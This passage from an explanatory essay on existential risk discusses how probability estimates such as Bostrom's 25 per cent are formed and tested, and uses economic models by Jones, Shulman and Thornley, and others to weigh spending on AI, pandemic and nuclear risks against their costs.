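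Rowe and Beard give the example of an estimate, with 90 per cent confidence, that the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 per cent a year. The top of the range is 7,000 times the bottom. Officials and journalists tend to turn such a range into a single number by taking the middle or one of the ends, or they conclude that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard argue that so high an upper limit is a reason to pay more attention. This is persuasive when a great deal of research has failed to bring the limit down, as with the possibility that the climate is extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, but much less so when the research hasn't been done, because people who know nothing about a hazard can always put a high upper limit on its probability.

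The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, uses one set of terms, such as "likely", for how probable something is, and another for how confident its experts are in that judgement. Someone estimating existential risk could likewise give a figure, such as "about 5 per cent", and say how much it would change if one method turned out to be wrong.

Imprecise probabilities leave some belief unassigned. In an example from Beard and colleagues, a person decides that human adaptability supports a 30 per cent probability that we will survive the next thousand years and a 10 per cent probability that we won't. She assigns the other 60 per cent to neither. For each piece of evidence, she should record only what it contributes and leave out her prior beliefs, which helps prevent double counting.

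A formula then combines the entries. One standard choice, Dempster's rule, multiplies the assignments together, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. Suppose (this second entry is invented) that the spread of dangerous technology gives 10 per cent to survival, 30 per cent to extinction and 60 per cent to neither. The two pieces of evidence contradict each other in

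(0.3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.10

of the combinations. Survival receives 0.27 of the total before rescaling, and so does extinction. Dividing by the remaining 0.90 gives 30 per cent to each and leaves 40 per cent unassigned, so the probability of extinction is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. Like multiplying likelihood ratios, this assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

The range reflects how little the evidence settles, but it may not be enough to act on. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 50 per cent, a range of 30 to 70 doesn't settle whether to take it. A range is therefore better for reporting evidence, or when every figure within it would lead to the same decision. When the decision changes within the range, people have to choose a number or find another rule.

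Carlsmith got his range of roughly 1 to 40 per cent by multiplying all his low figures together and then all his high ones. This range is too wide if his errors about the separate premises are independent, because it is then very unlikely that they all go in the same direction. It may be about right if they come from one underlying error, such as a general tendency to take AI too seriously.

### Where the published figures come from

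Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard and sorted them by method. About 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. The review then graded ten methods on how well they use the evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, how easy they are for a small research group to use, and how useful the results are:

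| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how a system could fail) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (maps of how causes affect one another) | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
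| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that weight some experts more heavily | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

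The grades are informal, and the reviewers were less sure of some than others. Even a good, clear method can produce a poor estimate or leave people disagreeing. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, multiplying the chance that a researcher would become infected by the chance that the infection would spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

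Beard and colleagues most want more structured questioning of experts, in which people explain their estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. In one unpublished study, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked what fundamental reason ruled it out, and what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one expert still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. The questioning may have corrected a failure of imagination, or it may have led the experts towards the answer Manheim expected. The 2022 tournament later tried something similar on a much larger scale, and its participants hardly changed their estimates.

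Seth Baum's reply, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, raises a more basic problem. (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs.) For any event that might cause an existential catastrophe,

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(the harm passes the threshold, given the event)

The reviewers set their threshold at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the studies they collected estimate only the chance of an event such as a nuclear war or a large eruption. These studies don't estimate whether the survivors could recover, which would require research into what happens afterwards. So although there are 67 published figures, far fewer of them are estimates of existential catastrophe.

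Baum also noticed that the methods that give the best results are generally the hardest to use, as the grades in the table show. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox 2020) accepts this but says researchers could easily improve on both counts. For example, stating one's assumptions and uncertainty takes almost no effort, and many of the reviewed studies didn't do it. Baum's third point is that a number matters only if it could change a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, people should take it whatever the size of the risk.

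*Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) found that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method. It compared seven methods, from asking people to computer-intensive modelling of many possible worlds, on criteria including effort, transparency and credibility with policymakers, and recommended combining them. According to Beard and colleagues, Tonn and Stiefel would show the results of every method to a panel of experts before asking for their overall judgement. Beard and colleagues worry that this would make the experts think alike. It would also make double counting hard to avoid, since several results would share the same evidence and the experts could count it once for each result.

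### Testing Bostrom's 25 per cent

By Bostrom's own account, three of his indirect arguments give little reason to change the odds much, so they probably contributed little to his figure. He writes that Great Filter arguments "cannot tell us very much" about our chances of becoming posthuman, and that applying the doomsday argument to our actual case "would be a mistake". He also considers the evidence on biases ambiguous.

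The simulation argument is the best remaining candidate. In the earlier example, a reader who was certain she was not in a simulation had to raise her probability that civilisations almost never become posthuman from 20 to 40 per cent, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. That moves an estimate substantially towards Bostrom's figure, which has no deadline and includes failing to become posthuman. But the argument has this effect only for someone who rules out being simulated, and Bostrom thinks being simulated deserves a significant probability.

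Suppose, generously, that all the indirect arguments together double the odds of catastrophe. To finish at 25 per cent, Bostrom would have had to start with odds of 1 to 6, a direct estimate of about 14 per cent. If the arguments tripled the odds, he would have had to start at 10 per cent. For him to start as low as 5 per cent, they would have to multiply the odds by more than 6. So unless the indirect arguments are much stronger than he says, most of the figure must come from his direct judgement of the technologies.

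Beard and colleagues read the paper differently. To them, he seems to have started with a prior based on analytical arguments and then updated it on the balance of evidence. The order wouldn't affect the result, since odds can be multiplied in any order. Nor would it give the indirect arguments more weight, because arguments he considers weak can't justify a high prior any better than they can justify a large update.

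Bostrom bases his claim that advanced civilisation creates the most serious risks on "direct considerations", and leaves open whether indirect ones add any support. But he only describes and ranks the hazards, without giving them probabilities, so readers can't check how he got from the list to 25 per cent. He also argues that we have no reason to think the products of advanced civilisation won't destroy us. That is a reason not to assume we are safe, but it isn't a reason to choose 25 per cent over 5 per cent.

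The hazards ranked highest have also changed. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the leading candidate for a sudden extinction and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Ord's 2020 table has no separate entry for nanotechnology and attributes more than half the total risk to AI. Yet Ord's total of one in six is close to Bostrom's figure, since a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 would raise it to 25 per cent. Perhaps the danger from AI has grown while other dangers have shrunk. Or people who study this subject may start with a general sense of how precarious the future is and divide the risk among whichever technologies look most threatening at the time. This second explanation fits the tournament's finding that people who worried about one hazard tended to worry about the others.

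Bostrom also says that an estimate below 25 per cent would be misguided, which is a stronger claim than a personal estimate. To show that, he would need evidence that ought to persuade other people too. His indirect arguments give a reader who has examined the hazards and arrived at 5 per cent some reason to go a little higher, but she would reach 25 only if she shared his view of the technologies.

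## Why a one per cent probability still warrants attention

Bostrom thought that even a 1 per cent probability of existential catastrophe would merit very serious attention because so much is at stake. The stakes are large even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1 per cent chance that all of them die means 82 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), more than ten times the recorded toll of Covid-19.

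This figure covers only extinction, since other existential catastrophes might kill few people. Most victims of a catastrophe in 2095 would be people not yet born, so the interests of people alive today are a stronger reason to prevent catastrophes in the next few decades than later ones.

### The price of a small risk of death

Governments routinely put a price on small risks. They calculate the value of a statistical life, the sum worth spending to prevent one expected death, from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a figure of about that size.

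The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to extinction by AI. To remove a 1 per cent risk, each person should be willing to pay

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

which is more than a year's US output per head, about 85,000 dollars. The payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so it makes sense to spread it out. If the danger will come within 10 to 20 years, it amounts to 5 to 10 per cent of income each year.

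This simple multiplication leaves out two things. Each further sacrifice hurts more than the last, and the money is wasted if it doesn't lower the risk. Jones's model includes both. At the end of a single period, ten years in his baseline, a catastrophe may kill everyone. Until then, people choose what share of their income, s, to spend on reducing the risk, and they consume the rest. The best share satisfies

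s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. The effectiveness of spending is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 per cent of national income.

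For his main results, Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
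|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

### If spending doesn't work

Nobody knows how much of the risk from AI money can remove, and the answer can be zero spending. Let W be what people would pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk, in years of GDP. Let ξ be the share of that part that one year's GDP would eliminate, and T the number of years available. Jones shows that the best amount to spend is nothing if, roughly,

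ξ × T × W < 1

In the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best choice would be to spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent and a wide range of values for the other assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

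Jones's 1 per cent is also a risk within about a decade. A risk of 1 per cent by 2100, spread evenly, is only about 0.14 per cent per decade. With his other baseline assumptions, the product is then about 0.4, which implies spending nothing in the coming decade. But this result depends on how little initial spending lowers the risk in his baseline, where the first billion dollars of US spending reduces it by only about 1 in 8 million. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves, who suggest that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending on AI might have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If so, it would save about 3,300 American lives in expectation, worth some 33 billion dollars.

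Both figures for effectiveness are guesses. Still, someone who rejects a huge national programme can support a small one without contradiction, since the best measures may be far more effective than the average. It also makes sense to spend some of the early funding on finding out which measures work.

Jones uses Covid-19 as a check on his large numbers. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly because people limited their activities. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths altogether.

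The comparison is good evidence that people will give up a great deal to survive, but weaker evidence that they will do so to prevent extinction. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 lowered her own chance of falling ill, whereas no individual can protect herself from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### A 400-billion-dollar package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the tests that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution. They combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 per cent estimate for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a 17 per cent risk over a century, or 1.85 per cent over a decade, of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years,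 roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of precautions that would cost less than 400 billion dollars over the decade. It includes prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

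1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At 7 million dollars each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
4. The benefit might not arrive until the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year, the highest official rate, leaves 646 billion dollars.

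The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, even if one counts only the benefit to Americans already alive, which is 80 per cent of the total. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of 11.8 million dollars per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The doubtful assumption is that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The suggested justification is that it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit the evidence, but this restates the assumption more vividly without adding evidence for it. On the most cautious figures given, the package needs to lower the risk by only 0.062 points to break even. If the risk is 1.85 per cent a decade, that means removing about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk is a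 tenth as high, the package has to remove about a third.

The case for the pandemic measures is much more secure because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth 32 billion dollars a year. That is more than the proposed measures cost, even without counting any reduction in the risk of extinction.

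Governments have not funded these precautions, even though they seem to be good value. Shulman and Thornley's explanation is that anyone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit, and the same is true of countries. A trillion-dollar programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

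### What future generations add

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99 per cent of humanity. The difference is slight for people alive today, but he also counted all the future lives that extinction would prevent.

Those lives could be very numerous. Bostrom imagined in 2013 that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with an average lifespan of a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point then saves, in expectation,

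10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives. Ord and MacAskill likewise emphasise the trillions of people who might live if we avoid catastrophe. On this view even 1 per cent is an enormous risk, and so is a millionth of 1 per cent.

Many people reject the premise that it is a great loss if possible people never exist. Shulman and Thornley add that a government that accepted the argument would have reason to pay researchers to abandon any technology with even a slight risk, build sealed colonies deep underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures, which voters would not tolerate. They also criticise a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny for including future lives in its estimate of the cost of saving a life, then comparing that estimate with spending limits that governments designed for ordinary policies.

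Most of the case for acting on a one per cent risk holds even without counting future generations. Jones ignores them in his baseline, where the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8 per cent. Adding a future population the size of today's raises that to 29.5 per cent, which makes the programme larger, but the baseline already justifies having one. Shulman and Thornley argue that policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as policy devoted to the distant future, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test and later ones add less and less. In their illustration, there is a 10 per cent chance of an engineered outbreak and a 10 per cent chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research halves the first probability and wastewater monitoring halves the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage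 points of risk, but adding the other removes only another 0.25.

Concern for future generations matters most in justifying measures that would save few people now, such as a refuge stocked for rebuilding civilisation, which would hold only a tiny share of the population. If Americans were each willing to give 5 dollars a year for such measures, they would raise 1.65 billion dollars a year. Their willingness may depend on whether they have thought about the long-term future. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

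Caring about the distant future doesn't have to mean caring only about existential risk. Bostrom proposed that anyone acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that many other ways of improving the future may have comparable expected value.

### A risk is not the same as an opportunity

A tiny risk may be worth removing if that is cheap, whereas people have no reason to spend money on a large risk that nobody can reduce. Asteroids are among the least likely causes of extinction this century, but looking for them is effective. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for every life they could be expected to save, counting future lives.

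A 1 per cent risk isn't a sufficient reason to act, but the level of risk does limit how much action can achieve. Action can lower a 1 per cent risk by at most one percentage point, whereas it could lower a 25 per cent risk by two points and still leave most of the danger in place. A high estimate is also a good reason to look for remedies before anyone knows whether they exist.

### If later centuries are just as dangerous

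Bostrom's 100 million lives depend on humanity surviving for a very long time after this century. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows how much this matters. Suppose that each century of human life has the value v, and that each brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of all the centuries to come is

v(1 − r)/r

which is four centuries' worth if r is 20 per cent and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent.

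Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later ones. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, the value of this century and everything we can expect after it. The benefit is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20 per cent has the same value as halving a risk of 2 per cent, and neither can be worth more than one extra century.

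Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. That equals the value of a whole century if the risk is 1 per cent a century, but only a twenty-fifth of that if it is 25 per cent. The higher someone thinks the risk is in every century, the less reason they have to expect that reducing it now will secure a vast future.

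In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies this to Bostrom's example. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to reduce its risk to about two in a million per century. He also recalculates Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity programme would, on one of their models, cost 18 to 50 dollars per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent a century, the cost is 7,100 to 20,000 dollars, because something else will probably kill the people the programme saves. If the total risk is 1 per cent, the original figures hold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also assume that the programme lowers biological risk in every future century. If it works only in this one, the cost at a total risk of 1 per cent becomes 1,800 to 5,000 dollars. Good global health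 charities can save a year of life for about 100 dollars.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall. Thorstad calculates what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk would then be worth, if the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period:

| Length of the dangerous period | If the later risk is 1% a century | If the later risk is 0.01% a century |
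|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

He compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of the year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might as well enjoy himself.

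The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that the risk would fall as humanity's wisdom caught up with its power, though Thorstad complains that nobody has explained how this would happen. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise argument for expecting the risk to fall. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

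Yetter-Chappell's argument about small credences in high stakes applies here. If a reader gives the best case in the table a 1 per cent chance, that case alone adds 1.6 centuries of expected value, sixteen times the value of the same action if the danger never ends. Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis deserves even 1 per cent, because it requires the risk to fall by a factor of thousands and then stay low for a very long time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that even a humanity doomed in the long run could create immense value first, if advanced technology makes that possible in a short time.

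Thorstad's criticism is convincing against anyone who assumes both a permanently high risk and an astronomically valuable future. It doesn't affect the calculations by Jones or by Shulman and Thornley, which count only people alive today or soon to be born. Even on Thorstad's simplest model, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of a century of human existence.

### Discounting

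Economists usually give later benefits less weight, partly because money invested now will grow and because people are impatient. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, preventing a death in 2090 counts for about 15 per cent as much as preventing one today. At 7 per cent it counts for about 1.3 per cent. At 3 per cent, a constant stream of benefits that lasts for ever is worth only about 33 times one year's benefits today, so Bostrom's billion years of constant benefits would be worth no more than that.

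Some reasons for discounting future benefits are hard to defend when the benefits are lives. Interest rates are a reason to compare a safety programme with other investments, but they don't make a death in 2090 less bad for the person who dies. The chance that nobody will be there to benefit is a better reason to discount, and even a small annual chance has a large effect. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which allowed only for extinction, the whole future counts for about as much as 1,000 years of the present.

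Discounting therefore greatly weakens the argument from distant generations, and weakens the argument for preventing disasters late in this century. It has much less effect on the case for preventing a disaster in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley used the highest official discount rate, and their package of interventions still passed a cost-benefit test.

### Tiny probabilities

If we always multiply probabilities by stakes, even a tiny chance of a large enough prize outweighs anything else. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes a blogger who gives a 0.01 per cent chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ creates 10²⁸ lives in expectation, which would be better than saving everyone alive today. Pascal's wager has the same structure. Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward from God is a sufficient reason to believe,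 but one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers.

One way to avoid fanaticism about tiny probabilities is to ignore those below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. A 1 per cent risk is a thousand times Condorcet's threshold, the highest of the three. People also take far smaller risks seriously without being thought fanatical. They wear seat belts, for example, even though driving 500 miles carries only about a 1 in a million chance of death.

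The reply is incomplete, because a decision depends on the chance that the action makes a difference. For Shulman and Thornley's whole package, that chance is 1 in 1,000, still well above all three thresholds. For the billion dollars that Greaves and MacAskill discuss, it is 1 in 100,000, which is equal to Condorcet's threshold. A single donor's chance is much smaller still. Thorstad adds that an argument about the distant future also depends on the time of perils being real, the future population being huge and the moral theory being correct. Multiplying the probabilities of all these claims could give a result below even Monton's threshold, though a case based on people now alive doesn't depend on any of them.

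### The benefits that caution gives up

Some precautions have drawbacks beyond their financial cost. Slowing AI down might delay a great deal of economic growth and cures for diseases, and some people would die sooner than they would have with those cures.

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much danger such benefits could justify. In the paper's simple model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year people use it. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, so every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. Under that assumption, according to Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, people should use the AI for 40 years and then stop. By then, consumption would have grown 55-fold, and people would have run a one in three risk of extinction. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic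 policy research, reports that if the yearly risk doubles, they should never switch the AI on.

The answer depends even more on θ, the number in the interest-rate equation for how quickly extra money loses its value. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with an AI that would raise growth to 30 per cent but might kill everyone at the start. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, these are the largest risks worth taking:

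| θ | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The preferred value for the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5, which is closer to most measurements of how people treat risk. With a value above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so people who are already comfortable have little to gain from becoming extremely rich and nearly everything to lose. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.28 per cent implies that ordinary growth already gives people 99.72 per cent of the value of the best AI future. A reader who finds that hard to believe should accept a larger risk. The comparison also counts only consumption, and Jones found that people should be much more willing to accept the risk if AI would help them live longer.

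In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will otherwise die, so even a high probability of catastrophe might be worth accepting if superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

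Even if we leave out future generations, spending on protection is still justified, but the case for delay is weaker. Everyone now alive will die without a medical breakthrough, but humanity as a whole will not necessarily die out. Someone who cares about future generations therefore has much more to lose by rushing.

None of this counts against masks, vaccines or safety research, which don't require anyone to give up AI. Growiec and Prettner find that even with logarithmic utility, people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in their scenario grows by 30 per cent a year, so a permanent cut of 87.5 per cent leaves people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

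### Decisions at 1 per cent and at 25 per cent

Spread evenly, a 1 per cent risk by 2100 comes to about 0.14 per cent a decade, and Bostrom's 25 per cent comes to about 3.8 per cent. To show how much that difference matters, this comparison assumes for simplicity that the whole risk is of disasters that would kill most people, and that the methods above apply to it.

| Decision | At 1% by 2100 | At 25% by 2100 |
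|---|---|---|
| Prepare for pandemics like Covid-19 | Yes | Yes |
| Study the hazards and test cheap remedies | Yes | Yes |
| Buy the 400-billion-dollar package, on its authors' most cautious figures | Only if it removes about 46% of the decade's risk | Yes, if it removes about 1.6% |
| Spend on the scale of Jones's baseline | No | Yes, about 30% of GDP a year |

The first two rows are the same because those measures cost little or have other benefits that justify their cost. Taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert probably belongs with them, since a nuclear war could kill billions without ending humanity. Arguing about the exact probability is mostly a waste of time for these decisions.

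The last two rows differ greatly. A reader who puts the probability at 1 per cent could still support the package if she thought it would also prevent many smaller disasters, but she has no good reason to reorganise the economy around the threat. At 25 per cent she might have one, though the figure of 30 per cent of GDP depends on Jones's guess about how effective the spending would be.

The decision whether to build a dangerous technology at all is harder to fit into the table. Suppose the whole risk comes from AI and would arrive at once. On Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, people should refuse to build the AI whether the risk is 1 or 25 per cent. With logarithmic utility and growth of 30 per cent a year, they should build it at either risk. If the AI would raise growth to only 10 per cent a year, the largest acceptable risk with logarithmic utility is about 20 per cent, so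 they should build it at 1 per cent but not at 25.

The decision depends on the probability in that last case, but on the attitude to risk in the others. The people who make the decision may not share the public's attitude. Jones warns in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing than the average person to take such gambles.
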